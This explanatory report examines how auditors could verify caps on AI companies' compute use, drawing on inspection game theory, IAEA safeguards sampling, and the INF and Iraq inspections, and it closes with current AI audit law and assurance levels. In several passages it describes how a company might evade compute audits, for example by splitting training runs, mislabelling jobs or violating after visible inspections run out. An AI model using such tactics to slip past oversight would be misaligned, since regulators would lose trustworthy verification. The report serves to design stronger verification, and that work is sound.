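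### What an error of 6% would leave undecided

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to evade the audit. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is for a proposed audit and has not been measured in a real one.

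The size of a 6% error depends on what the 6% is a share of. Suppose a company reports using 20% of its compute for capabilities R&D. The true figure could be as high as 26% if the error is 6% of all compute, but no higher than 21.2% if it is 6% of the reported figure.

The difference is larger when the cap is low. Under Lifland's example of a 10% cap, an auditor with an error of six points could be sure of compliance only if the company reported 4% or less. With the relative error, a report of 9.4% would be low enough. The AI Futures Project has suggested minimums of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities R&D. An error of six points exceeds that 5%, so even a report of zero would not establish compliance.

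### Closing a cycle with discrepancies open

An auditor can close a cycle with open discrepancies if resolving all of them against the company would not change the decision. Suppose the cap is 30% of the company's compute and the company reports 20%. The auditor cannot explain another 3% and estimates an error of up to four points in the rest. The true figure is at most 27%, so the auditor can close the cycle. If the cap were 25%, the auditor would have to continue and should begin with the unexplained 3%. If that compute turned out to be harmless, the maximum would fall to 24%.

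Cankaya, writing about agreements between states, similarly says the verifier should ideally be confident that any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. An unresolved discrepancy that is too small to matter in one cycle may matter over a year. Random errors largely cancel out over many cycles. If the error in each cycle is typically one point in either direction, the average over 26 cycles is typically off by only 0.2 points. But if every discrepancy favors the company by one point, the average is off by one point, however many cycles the auditor includes.

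The auditor should record which way each discrepancy points. An e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the auditor checks it, suits recurring audits because they have no fixed end. If honest errors favour the company at most half the time, the auditor can bet that the true rate is 80%. The evidence starts at 1, and each discrepancy multiplies it by 1.6 if it favours the company and by 0.4 if it doesn't. Seven in a row in the company's favour raise it to about 27, above the threshold of 20 that limits the risk of wrongly accusing an honest company to 5%. The auditor would then have good reason to investigate all seven cycles together, even if closing each one had been right.

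This is possible only if the company has to keep its records from closed audit cycles and the auditor may reopen those cycles. The company also needs a deadline for explaining each open discrepancy, or it could delay its answers until the records are no longer useful.

### One inspection for two periods

An auditor who cannot examine every cycle thoroughly has to decide which ones to examine thoroughly and how much the company may know about the choice. Dresher's 1962 inspection game is a simple model of this decision, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes and extends. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other party, here the company, sees each inspection as it happens and can violate the rules once. If the inspector inspects in the period of the violation, the inspector always detects it and the game ends.

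With two periods and one inspection, the inspector receives +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the company complies throughout. The company receives the opposite. The outcome depends on what both do in the first period:

| First period | Company complies | Company violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector inspects in the first period and the company complies, no inspection is left for the second. The company then violates safely, and the inspector receives −1. If the inspector waits and the company complies, the inspector can still inspect in the second period, so the company complies again and the result is 0.

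Let *p* be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. A company that complies at first gives the inspector an average of −*p*. One that violates immediately gives *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. The company will choose whichever is worse for the inspector. A higher *p* reduces the first amount and increases the second, so the inspector does best where they are equal:

−*p* = 2*p* − 1, so *p* = 1/3.

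The value of the game, the inspector's average result when both sides play optimally, is therefore −1/3. By the same reasoning, the company violates in the first period with probability 1/3. Overall, the company violates undetected in four cases out of nine, the inspector catches it in one, and it complies in the other four.

While the inspector still has the inspection available, it deters the company without consuming any resources. The deterrent is gone once the company has seen the inspector use it. Announcing the date in advance is even worse, because the company then violates in the other period and the value falls to −1.

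The inspector would do better if the company could not see whether the inspection had happened. The inspector could then choose either period with probability 1/2, so a violation in either would be as likely to fail as to succeed, and the game's value to the inspector would rise to 0. An auditor with permanent access to a company's logs can come close to this by requesting the same records in every cycle and examining only some of them thoroughly.

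### Two to eight inspections in a year

For *n* periods, *m* inspections and a single violation, the value in von Stengel's general solution becomes

−C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. With two periods and one inspection this is −1/(1 + 2) = −1/3, as before. With 12 periods and two inspections it is −55/(1 + 12 + 66) = −55/79.

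The table gives the values for 12 periods, such as the months of a year. If the inspections are hidden and the inspector spreads them evenly, each period has a probability of *m*/12 of being inspected. When violations are repeated, the company gains 1 for each successful violation and continues until the inspector catches it. The first term of the formula's denominator stays the same, but the numerator becomes C(*n*, *m* + 1).

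| Inspections | One violation, visible inspections | One violation, hidden inspections | Repeated violations, visible inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.70 | −0.67 | −2.78 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 8 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.06 |

Each additional pair of inspections improves the value by less than the one before. If the company can violate only once, going from two visible inspections to four improves the value by 0.28, and going from six to eight improves it by 0.14. If the company can violate repeatedly, going from two to four improves it by almost 1.8. A company can misuse compute in every cycle, so the column for repeated violations is the relevant one for an auditor considering a cut from four inspections to two.

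The best plan also saves inspections for later. With six inspections for 12 periods, the inspector uses one in the first period with a probability of 41%, rather than the 50% that an even spread would give. Von Stengel shows that these probabilities don't depend on how many violations the company intends or has already got away with, provided that the penalty is proportional to the gain. An auditor who doesn't know what happened in the unexamined cycles can therefore follow the same plan.

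Real audits differ from the game in ways that can help or harm the auditor. Inspections may miss violations, and if they find only 80% of them, the value of the game with two periods and one inspection falls from −0.33 to −0.38. But an auditor with reliable logs can look back over earlier cycles, while the inspector in the game can discover only a violation in the current period.

### Publishing the odds but not the draw

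Von Stengel also examines a version in which the inspector publicly commits to the inspection probabilities and then decides at random in each period whether to inspect. The company then complies as long as any inspections remain and violates as soon as they run out. If the penalty for a failed violation equals the gain from a successful one, the probability that inspections run out early and a violation follows equals the number in the table's column for one violation and visible inspections. For 12 periods, this probability is 70% with two inspections and 4% with eight.

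A company can exploit a fixed number of inspections by counting them. An auditor can avoid this by giving every cycle the same chance of a thorough audit, whatever happened before. Past audits then need not be secret, because knowing about them doesn't help the company predict the next one. Von Stengel similarly suggests that treaties could specify an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

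The chance of a thorough audit needed to deter cheating depends on the penalty. If a company gains one unit from a successful violation and loses four from a failed one, it can expect to lose by cheating once that chance exceeds 20%. (The earlier figure of 25% assumed that the company kept its gain even if exposed.) With 26 cycles a year, a 20% chance means about five thorough audits a year on average. The actual number would be between two and eight in about nine years out of ten, so the auditor needs enough money in reserve to avoid visibly running out before the year ends.

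An auditor can publish the audit probabilities without losing the deterrent. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor who publishes them and also sets a fine. Its main example is a hospital that audits how its employees use patients' records. The auditor can examine only one of several targets, and the employee knows the probabilities but not which target the auditor has drawn.

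Suppose a company could gain three units by mislabelling its internal inference or one unit by mislabelling its safety research. If caught, it gains nothing and pays a fine of one unit. The auditor can examine one category in each cycle. The auditor does best by examining internal inference with probability 2/3 and safety research with probability 1/3, but mislabelling either category still earns the company 1/3 of a unit on average. If the fine is two units and the probabilities are 5/8 and 3/8, mislabelling either category loses the company 1/8 of a unit on average, so it does better to comply. Blocki and colleagues also count the harm done by high fines, such as a climate of fear among the staff, so an auditor cannot simply replace audits with ever larger fines.

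Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated strategic reporting in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* and found that keeping a randomised schedule private helped the auditor.

Keeping the draw secret also makes it harder for outsiders to know whether the auditor is doing its job. The auditor could deposit a commitment to its random schedule before the year begins and reveal the schedule afterwards. A regulator could then confirm that the thorough audits took place when the schedule required them.

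### Totals or individual jobs

Dean and Larsen would base a slowdown on aggregate figures, especially the share of compute used for capabilities R&D. Cankaya considers such figures too coarse for an agreement between rival states and wants evidence that can identify every job, down to a single pass of data through a model.

Part of the disagreement comes from the different rules each side has in mind. A cap on capabilities R&D limits the share of compute used for it, so an accurate measure of that share is enough to check compliance. Cankaya considers rules that allow only approved models, forbid certain uses, or require models to reason in a form that people can follow. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A company can do this without changing its total compute use or how it divides compute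 between training and inference.

Dean and Larsen assume the auditor's opponent is a company that has to fear liability. Cankaya assumes it is a state working with all its companies, so he relies on network taps instead of the operator's logs.

The two positions are closer in practice than they seem, because Dean and Larsen's totals are also based on a log of individual jobs. A verifier cannot trust the share of compute used for capabilities R&D without examining some of the jobs counted in it. The positions still differ on whether the company's own log is good enough, and whether an auditor can stop once the total is accurate to within a few per cent.

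A few per cent of a large company's compute is still a lot. Suppose a company has the equivalent of one million H100s running at 40% utilisation. In two weeks, 1% of them could perform about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost half the EU threshold of 10^25, and 6% could perform 2.9 × 10^25, about three-quarters of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An error of this size may be acceptable if the purpose is to slow research by cutting its compute to a third, but it is far too large if the purpose is to show that the company did not carry out a particular forbidden run. In that case, the auditor would have to examine individual jobs, even if the total was well below the cap.

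Cankaya leaves open how large an evasion would have to be to matter, and asks whether identifying every job is too ambitious. He expects that even sparse sampling would mean screening millions of jobs a day, which would require automation.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors check whether the jobs that use the most compute are capabilities research. This would find a large training run with far fewer checks than a search of every job. A company could respond by splitting the run into smaller jobs, so the auditor would have to add up the compute of related jobs, as Seferis and Fist propose for cloud providers. The auditor should also sample some of the remaining jobs at random, with probability proportional to their compute, so that every job has some chance of being examined.

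## How physical inspections were reduced, ended or left open

No verifier of AI training has yet had to decide whether years of clean results are enough. Arms inspectors and the governments that send them have made such decisions several times. The IAEA inspects some states less intensively once it has reached a judgement about the whole country. The United States and the Soviet Union set an end date for their missile inspections before the inspections began. The UN Security Council voted to end the inspectors' mandate in Iraq while several of their questions were still open.

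### Eighty-eight containers out of 200

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let it check that none goes to weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and the removal of material for weapons or unknown purposes is called diversion. The IAEA measures diversion in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production.

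In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built the necessary plants and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal, or metal of highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
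| The same materials as pure compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Inspections should be frequent enough that the time available for detection roughly matches the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The glossary's 2001 edition set the detection goals at one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside irradiated fuel, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for less enriched uranium. The one-month goal is a poor match for metal, because a state that removed metal just after a monthly check could have the metal parts ready about three weeks before the next check.

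The significant quantity determines how many items the inspectors check. IAEA (1982), a manual on statistical methods, uses the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)).

Here *N* is the number of items in the store, *b* is the accepted chance of a miss, and *d* is the number of items a state would have to falsify to divert a significant quantity. An inspector who checks *n* items misses any given item with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and misses all *d* falsified items with probability about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

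Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. To divert 8 kg, the state has to empty four of them, so *d* = 4.

| Detection probability | Containers to check | Extra containers for each added percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 32 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 88 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 137 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 197 | 60 |

The last row does not come from the formula. Once 197 containers have been checked, only three remain, so at least one of the four empty ones must have been among those checked. The glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as the common low, medium and high levels of verification, so even the high level is below the point in the table where the number of containers to check rises steeply.

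The formula slightly overstates how many containers need inspecting, because each container that passes makes the remaining ones more likely to be false. The exact calculation gives 87 and 136 containers instead of 88 and 137. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the difference is at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

The number of checks needed depends more on how many items a diversion would affect than on the size of the store. The manual gives the example of a fuel plant with 360 cans of mixed oxide powder, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty more than 21 cans to divert 8 kg, so 48 checks give a 95% chance of detection. The store with 200 larger containers needs 106 checks for the same chance.

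The formula also assumes that all items hold the same amount. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that this is generally not quite true. If two of the 200 containers held 4 kg each, a state could empty only those two, and 88 checks would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of them, instead of 90%.

### When more measurements stop helping

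A state could take a little from many containers rather than emptying them, and inspectors might not notice in a quick check. The manual therefore plans separately for large, medium and small falsifications.

One of its examples of a quick check is to tip a container and feel whether it weighs about the right amount. The inspector might notice if more than half the contents were missing. A state that took slightly less than half from each container would have to tamper with at least eight containers to obtain 8 kg. To detect this with 90% probability, the inspector has to measure 51 containers precisely, in addition to the 88 quick checks.

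When falsifications are small, no single container looks wrong. Taking 40 grams from each of the 200 containers removes 8 kg in total but only 2% of each container's contents. The inspector therefore has to measure a sample, compare the results with the operator's figures and estimate the difference for the whole store. A larger sample reduces the effect of random measurement errors on this estimate, but not of systematic ones, such as those from a wrongly calibrated instrument.

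In a constructed example, a store holds 400 kg and the systematic error is typically 1% of that, or 4 kg. If false alarms are limited to 1%, which the glossary gives as a typical limit, the inspector would detect a loss of 8 kg only about 37% of the time, even after measuring every container with no random error. The manual advises planners to look at how the detection probability changes with the sample size, because measuring more items beyond a certain point "may not be worth the effort". The remedy would be a better instrument or a different check.

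Splitting a diversion between stores does not help the state. If there are two stores like the one in the example and the inspector checks 88 containers in each, a state that takes two containers from each has about a 31% chance of escaping detection in any one store and about a 10% chance of escaping in both, the same as if it had taken all four from one store. The manual tests three ways of taking 1,500 kg of uranium from seven groups of items in a fuel plant, and the actual chance of a miss is between 4.3% and 4.9%, below the 5% the plan allows.

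### A judgement about the whole state

All these calculations concern declared material. In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear activities in several states, including Iraq, whose declared material they had been checking. The IAEA then began looking for ways to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state gives the IAEA more information and lets its inspectors into more places.

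If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), it must have found no sign of:

- diversion of declared material;
- undeclared production or processing of material at declared sites;
- undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

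To reach these findings, the IAEA compares the state's reports with the results of its own inspections and with information from public sources and third parties. It checks whether the state submitted everything required and gave access to its sites. It must also address every anomaly and inconsistency that comes up. The statement gives no probability for the result, and according to the glossary, absolute assurance is not possible. The IAEA therefore accepts as sufficient a detection probability for declared items and a wider judgement about the state.

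The conclusion allows fewer checks because the original inspection schedule assumed that any state might have hidden plants for turning diverted material into bomb parts. With such a plant, a state could, for example, turn irradiated fuel into plutonium metal within one to three months. If the IAEA is satisfied that no such plant exists, the state would first have to build one, which gives inspectors more time to notice that fuel is missing. The passage in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's document therefore accepts longer detection times where the IAEA has drawn this conclusion and maintained it.

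The glossary says that checks at some facilities in such states can be less intensive than the standard criteria require. In the store with 200 containers, going from the high to the medium level of verification would reduce the sample from 88 to 32. The IAEA decides where to reduce checks by working out how a particular state could obtain one significant quantity, for example by diverting irradiated fuel from a reactor and processing it secretly. This analysis considers the state's technical abilities, not its intentions.

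Unpredictable visits can replace some scheduled ones. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator reports its activities almost as they happen to an electronic "mailbox", and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore commits to its reports before it knows whether anyone will check them. Without such visits, the IAEA has to inspect several plants at about the same time, in case an operator borrows material from another plant to hide a shortage.

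Comprehensive agreements also legally require the IAEA to keep the number and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Sites with very little material get at most one routine inspection a year.

The IAEA can permanently end safeguards on a batch of nuclear material once the state has used it up, diluted it until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or made it practically impossible to recover. The IAEA's right to verify a nuclear facility's design lasts until it has confirmed that the facility is decommissioned. In both cases, the IAEA stops because the material or facility can no longer physically be used for a violation, regardless of how much it trusts the state.

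### How a state can lose the conclusion

The IAEA drew its first broader conclusion in 1999. By 2023, it had drawn one for 74 of the 136 states with both agreements, and 70 of them had the reduced system of checks for at least part of the year. For 2024, it drew the conclusion for 75 of 137 states, including Morocco for the first time. For 2025, Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports 75 of 138. The IAEA was still assessing whether the other 63 had anything undeclared, and vouched only for their declared material.

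Each statement covers one year, so the IAEA has to renew the conclusion annually. A state can lose the conclusion, and with it the justification for fewer checks, if the IAEA finds signs of undeclared work, cannot explain an inconsistency or no longer has the access it needs. The reduction is easier to reverse than an end to inspections would be, because inspectors still visit and the state still has to report.

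The IAEA can also stop drawing a conclusion about a state that has done nothing suspicious. Since the 1970s, many states with little or no nuclear activity have had agreements that suspend most safeguards procedures. Under the original version, the state did not have to send a first inventory, and the IAEA had no right to verify anything there. The IAEA revised the text in 2005 and asked these states to adopt the new version. In its statement for 2023, it warned that it would stop drawing conclusions for states that kept the old one, and IAEA (2025) says that it can no longer draw them. Sada El-Balad reports that 11 states were still in this position at the end of 2025. The IAEA had found nothing wrong in them, but it had decided that a clean result from such a weak method no longer supported a conclusion.

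Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, some restrictions were to end after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA reached the broader conclusion. The accompanying UN resolution, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), asks the IAEA to report as soon as it reaches that conclusion. The IAEA never reached it for Iran, and the eight years ran out in 2023. This arrangement rewards a state for convincing the inspectors early, but the state can also wait for the date without ever convincing them.

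For 2025, the IAEA could not reach even the narrower conclusion about all of Iran's declared material. In a joint statement published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said that Iran had not let inspectors into its most sensitive sites for a year. The material that the IAEA could not verify included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. If all of it is enriched to 60%, the highest level that Iran has produced, it contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Such material has a conversion time of weeks. The four governments accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but argue that Iran allows visits when it considers them useful. Without access, the IAEA can neither establish nor rule out that Iran has diverted the uranium.

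### Missile inspections with an end date

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty entered into force in June 1988, and within three years they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Article XI of the treaty fixed the amount of inspection in advance. Each side could visit the other's declared missile sites at short notice up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and ten times a year for the last five, or about 185 times in total. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that resembled part of a banned one. All these inspection rights ended after 13 years, on 31 May 2001,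 but the ban on the missiles had no end date.

The inspections became less frequent and then ended on a date set by the treaty, regardless of what inspectors found. They could not be ended early because of a clean record or extended because of an unresolved suspicion.

There was a reasonable case for ending the inspections. Because the treaty banned the missiles completely, finding even one would prove a violation, and nobody had to count permitted missiles. A missile hidden in 1988 would also have become less reliable each year without test flights, which the other side could watch for with satellites and other intelligence systems. But this argument applies only to old missiles. A party could develop a new one at any time, and the reasons for doing so might become stronger after 2001.

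In July 2014, the US State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a banned cruise missile, which the United States later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018, Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had probably begun the project by the mid-2000s. He said Russia first tested the missile to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles not intended for use from the ground, and then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each kind of test might have looked legal by itself, but according to Coats, the two together gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

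The finding came from US intelligence, and the United States did not publish the underlying data. NATO governments endorsed the finding. Russia denied the violation, said the range was below 500 km, and displayed the missile's container and launcher in January 2019. The United States replied that a display could not establish how far the missile flew. It left the treaty in August 2019.

According to the United States, the violation began after the inspections had stopped, but inspectors might have missed it even if they had stayed. The short-notice visits covered listed sites, and the permanent monitoring covered Votkinsk, whereas a different company, Novator, developed the 9M729. To be effective, longer inspections would have needed wider rights, such as access to suspected test sites.

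The end of inspections removed one way of settling the dispute. The treaty's joint commission still met in 2016 and 2017, but neither side had a right to send inspectors to examine the missile. The United States had evidence that satisfied its own government and its allies, but the two sides had no agreed procedure for testing it against Russia's denial.

### Iraq's missing records

The Security Council's Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 km and its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the rest. The ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all the required actions. The resolution did not specify how much uncertainty the Council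 could accept.

UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud-type missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. It supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients. It also had Iraq's main factory for biological agents demolished. By 1998, the IAEA had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme and had found no sign that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of weapon material.

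For each type of weapon, the inspectors tried to match what Iraq had imported or made against what it had used, lost, destroyed or kept. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991, leaving few records. Until 1995 it also denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors could dig up fragments, but they could not always establish how many weapons they came from.

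One gap arose from an Iraqi air force document, which recorded that aircraft had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared using 19,500 in that period. Hans Blix, who led the later inspections, told the Security Council that the missing 6,500 bombs would have contained about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have hidden them, but the document or the declaration might also have been wrong. Inspectors could not establish how many bombs Iraq had dropped in the 1980s by visiting more sites.

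Another gap concerned anthrax. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it in 1991. Soil tests could confirm that anthrax had been poured onto the ground, but not how much. Blix saw strong indications that Iraq had made more than it declared.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. The following year, a Security Council panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim concluded that most of the banned programmes had been eliminated but that important questions remained. It also said that further investigation by the existing methods might be yielding less and less. The panel recommended handling the open questions within a permanent monitoring system, which would have let the Council stop trying to account for every past weapon and material while still watching for new production. The IAEA had already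 told the Council that inspectors could not prove the absence of easily hidden items without some uncertainty, and that how much uncertainty to accept was a policy judgement.

### Diminishing returns or an interrupted search

A new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), began inspections in Iraq in November 2002. In less than four months, it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which UN inspectors had never visited. It found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but its list of unresolved issues was still long when the inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

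The inspections had arguably reached diminishing returns. Many of the remaining questions were about events more than a decade earlier, and the evidence was gone. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so finding another empty site did little to rule out that it had moved weapons elsewhere. The American government argued that more inspectors and more time could not make up for a lack of Iraqi cooperation. The Amorim panel accepted that the searches were yielding little but drew the opposite policy conclusion, proposing long-term monitoring.

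On the other reading, the inspections were working and the war cut them short. Iraq was destroying missiles, and inspectors were reaching sites without serious obstruction. On 7 March 2003, Blix told the Security Council that the key remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years. The IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors also tested information from foreign intelligence services, which gave governments evidence about the quality of their intelligence as well as about the sites. Blix later told the BBC that the inspectors had found anything at only three of the sites suggested to them, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

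The disagreement depends partly on how likely the inspectors were to find a stockpile if there was one. In a hypothetical example, a government is 80% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. If four months of inspections would find them half the time, a clean result lowers its confidence to 67%, and another four clean months lower it to 50%. If the chance of finding them is only 10%, its confidence falls to 78% and then to 76%. The government has good reason to wait for more inspections in the first case but little in the second, unless the inspectors get better information or more help from Iraqi staff.

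The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, tested the earlier conclusions. Unlike UN inspectors, it could detain and question officials and search government archives. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, and no stocks of biological weapons. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and had kept some ambiguity about his weapons to deter Iran.

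The group's findings help explain why inspectors could never account for all of Iraq's anthrax. According to an addendum published in 2005, Iraqi scientists had dumped some of it near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and were afraid to admit it. The omission left gaps in their story that inspectors treated as a possible sign of hidden stocks.

Iraq was not completely free of chemical weapons either. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American forces had recovered about 5,000 old chemical munitions since 2004, all made before 1991 and many of them corroded. They could still injure the soldiers who handled them. An account of every chemical munition in Iraq would have had to include them, even though they were not evidence of an active programme.

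For four years after its inspectors left Iraq, UNMOVIC studied satellite images and recorded what it had learned, but it never returned. In June 2007, the Security Council ended its mandate and that of the IAEA's special inspections in Resolution 1762. The American and British governments had assured the Council that Iraq's known banned weapons were gone or harmless, and the Iraqi government had promised not to acquire new ones. Fourteen members voted in favour. Russia abstained, objecting that the Council still had no clear answer from the inspectors on Iraq's weapons. The Council thus made a political decision to end the inspections, without stating in the resolution that the inspectors' questions had been answered.

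## Who decides today that an audit of an AI company is finished

An AI company under audit usually decides how long outside auditors may look and what they may see, whereas in Iraq the Security Council decided when the inspections were over. An audit can end because the evidence is good enough for a conclusion, or because time, money or access has run out. The auditor writes a report in either case, and readers can tell which happened only if the auditor is free to explain why the work stopped.

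### What the law settles so far

The European Commission has strong legal powers to keep an inquiry open. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can demand documents from their developers. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

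The Act also has something close to a rule for closing a case. When the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The Act does not list the evidence the Commission must see first, so the Commission has discretion over closing the case. The Act leaves the details of proceedings that could end in a fine to separate Commission rules.

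California relies more on the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to verify the claims. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to be audited. The 2025 versions of two other California bills would not have settled when an audit is complete. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers.

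SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An annual requirement sets when the report is due, but the auditor may not have enough evidence by then. A deadline therefore works as a stopping rule only if the auditor must also meet a standard of evidence and may withhold a clean report.

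On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could satisfy that wording with a four-day test or a permanent team. NPR also reported that no law yet required outside evaluations or specified how extensive they must be, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them.

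### Sufficient appropriate evidence

Financial auditors also work to deadlines, but under the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use, they can finish only when they have enough evidence of good enough quality. The standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence for an opinion on the company's accounts, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. According to the standards, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. A blind spot presents the same difficulty. Under the standards, difficulty, time and cost are also not in themselves valid reasons to leave out a procedure that has no alternative, or to accept unpersuasive evidence.

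The aim is reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning none large enough to influence the people who rely on them. Auditors often plan for it with a simple model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Suppose that inherent risk is 80%, control risk is 50% and the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. The auditor can then accept at most a 12.5% chance of missing an existing error. If the error affects 5% of the items, the auditor needs 41 random checks to meet this limit. If the company had no working controls, the auditor would need 55.

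The 5% is the chance, judged before the tests, that an error exists and nobody catches it. If the tests find no error, the probability that one exists would be 7.7%. Both figures depend on estimates of the first two risks, which auditors usually rate as high, medium or low instead of as percentages.

An auditor who cannot approve the accounts has three other opinions to choose from:

| Problem | Limited to part of the accounts | Affects the accounts as a whole |
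|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a material misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The second row covers an audit that runs out of time before the auditor has enough evidence. If management is the cause, for example because it refuses to hand over records, the auditor first asks it to lift the restriction and then informs those who oversee management. If that fails and other procedures cannot supply the evidence, the auditor has to qualify the opinion, disclaim it or, in serious cases, resign. A company therefore cannot get a clean opinion by waiting until the auditor's time is up.

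AI auditing has borrowed parts of this system but has no accepted equivalent of the whole. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of an AI company entails. Financial accounts are also easier to audit, because they cover a completed year and follow rules about what they must contain. A developer's safety claims have no standard form, and the models they describe may change during the audit.

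### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for describing how much an AI audit can establish comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Mainly what one system can do and how well its safeguards work, with much reliance on the company's statements |
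| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs, compute records, information on past incidents; interviews across departments | How the company manages risk more broadly, with less reliance on its statements |
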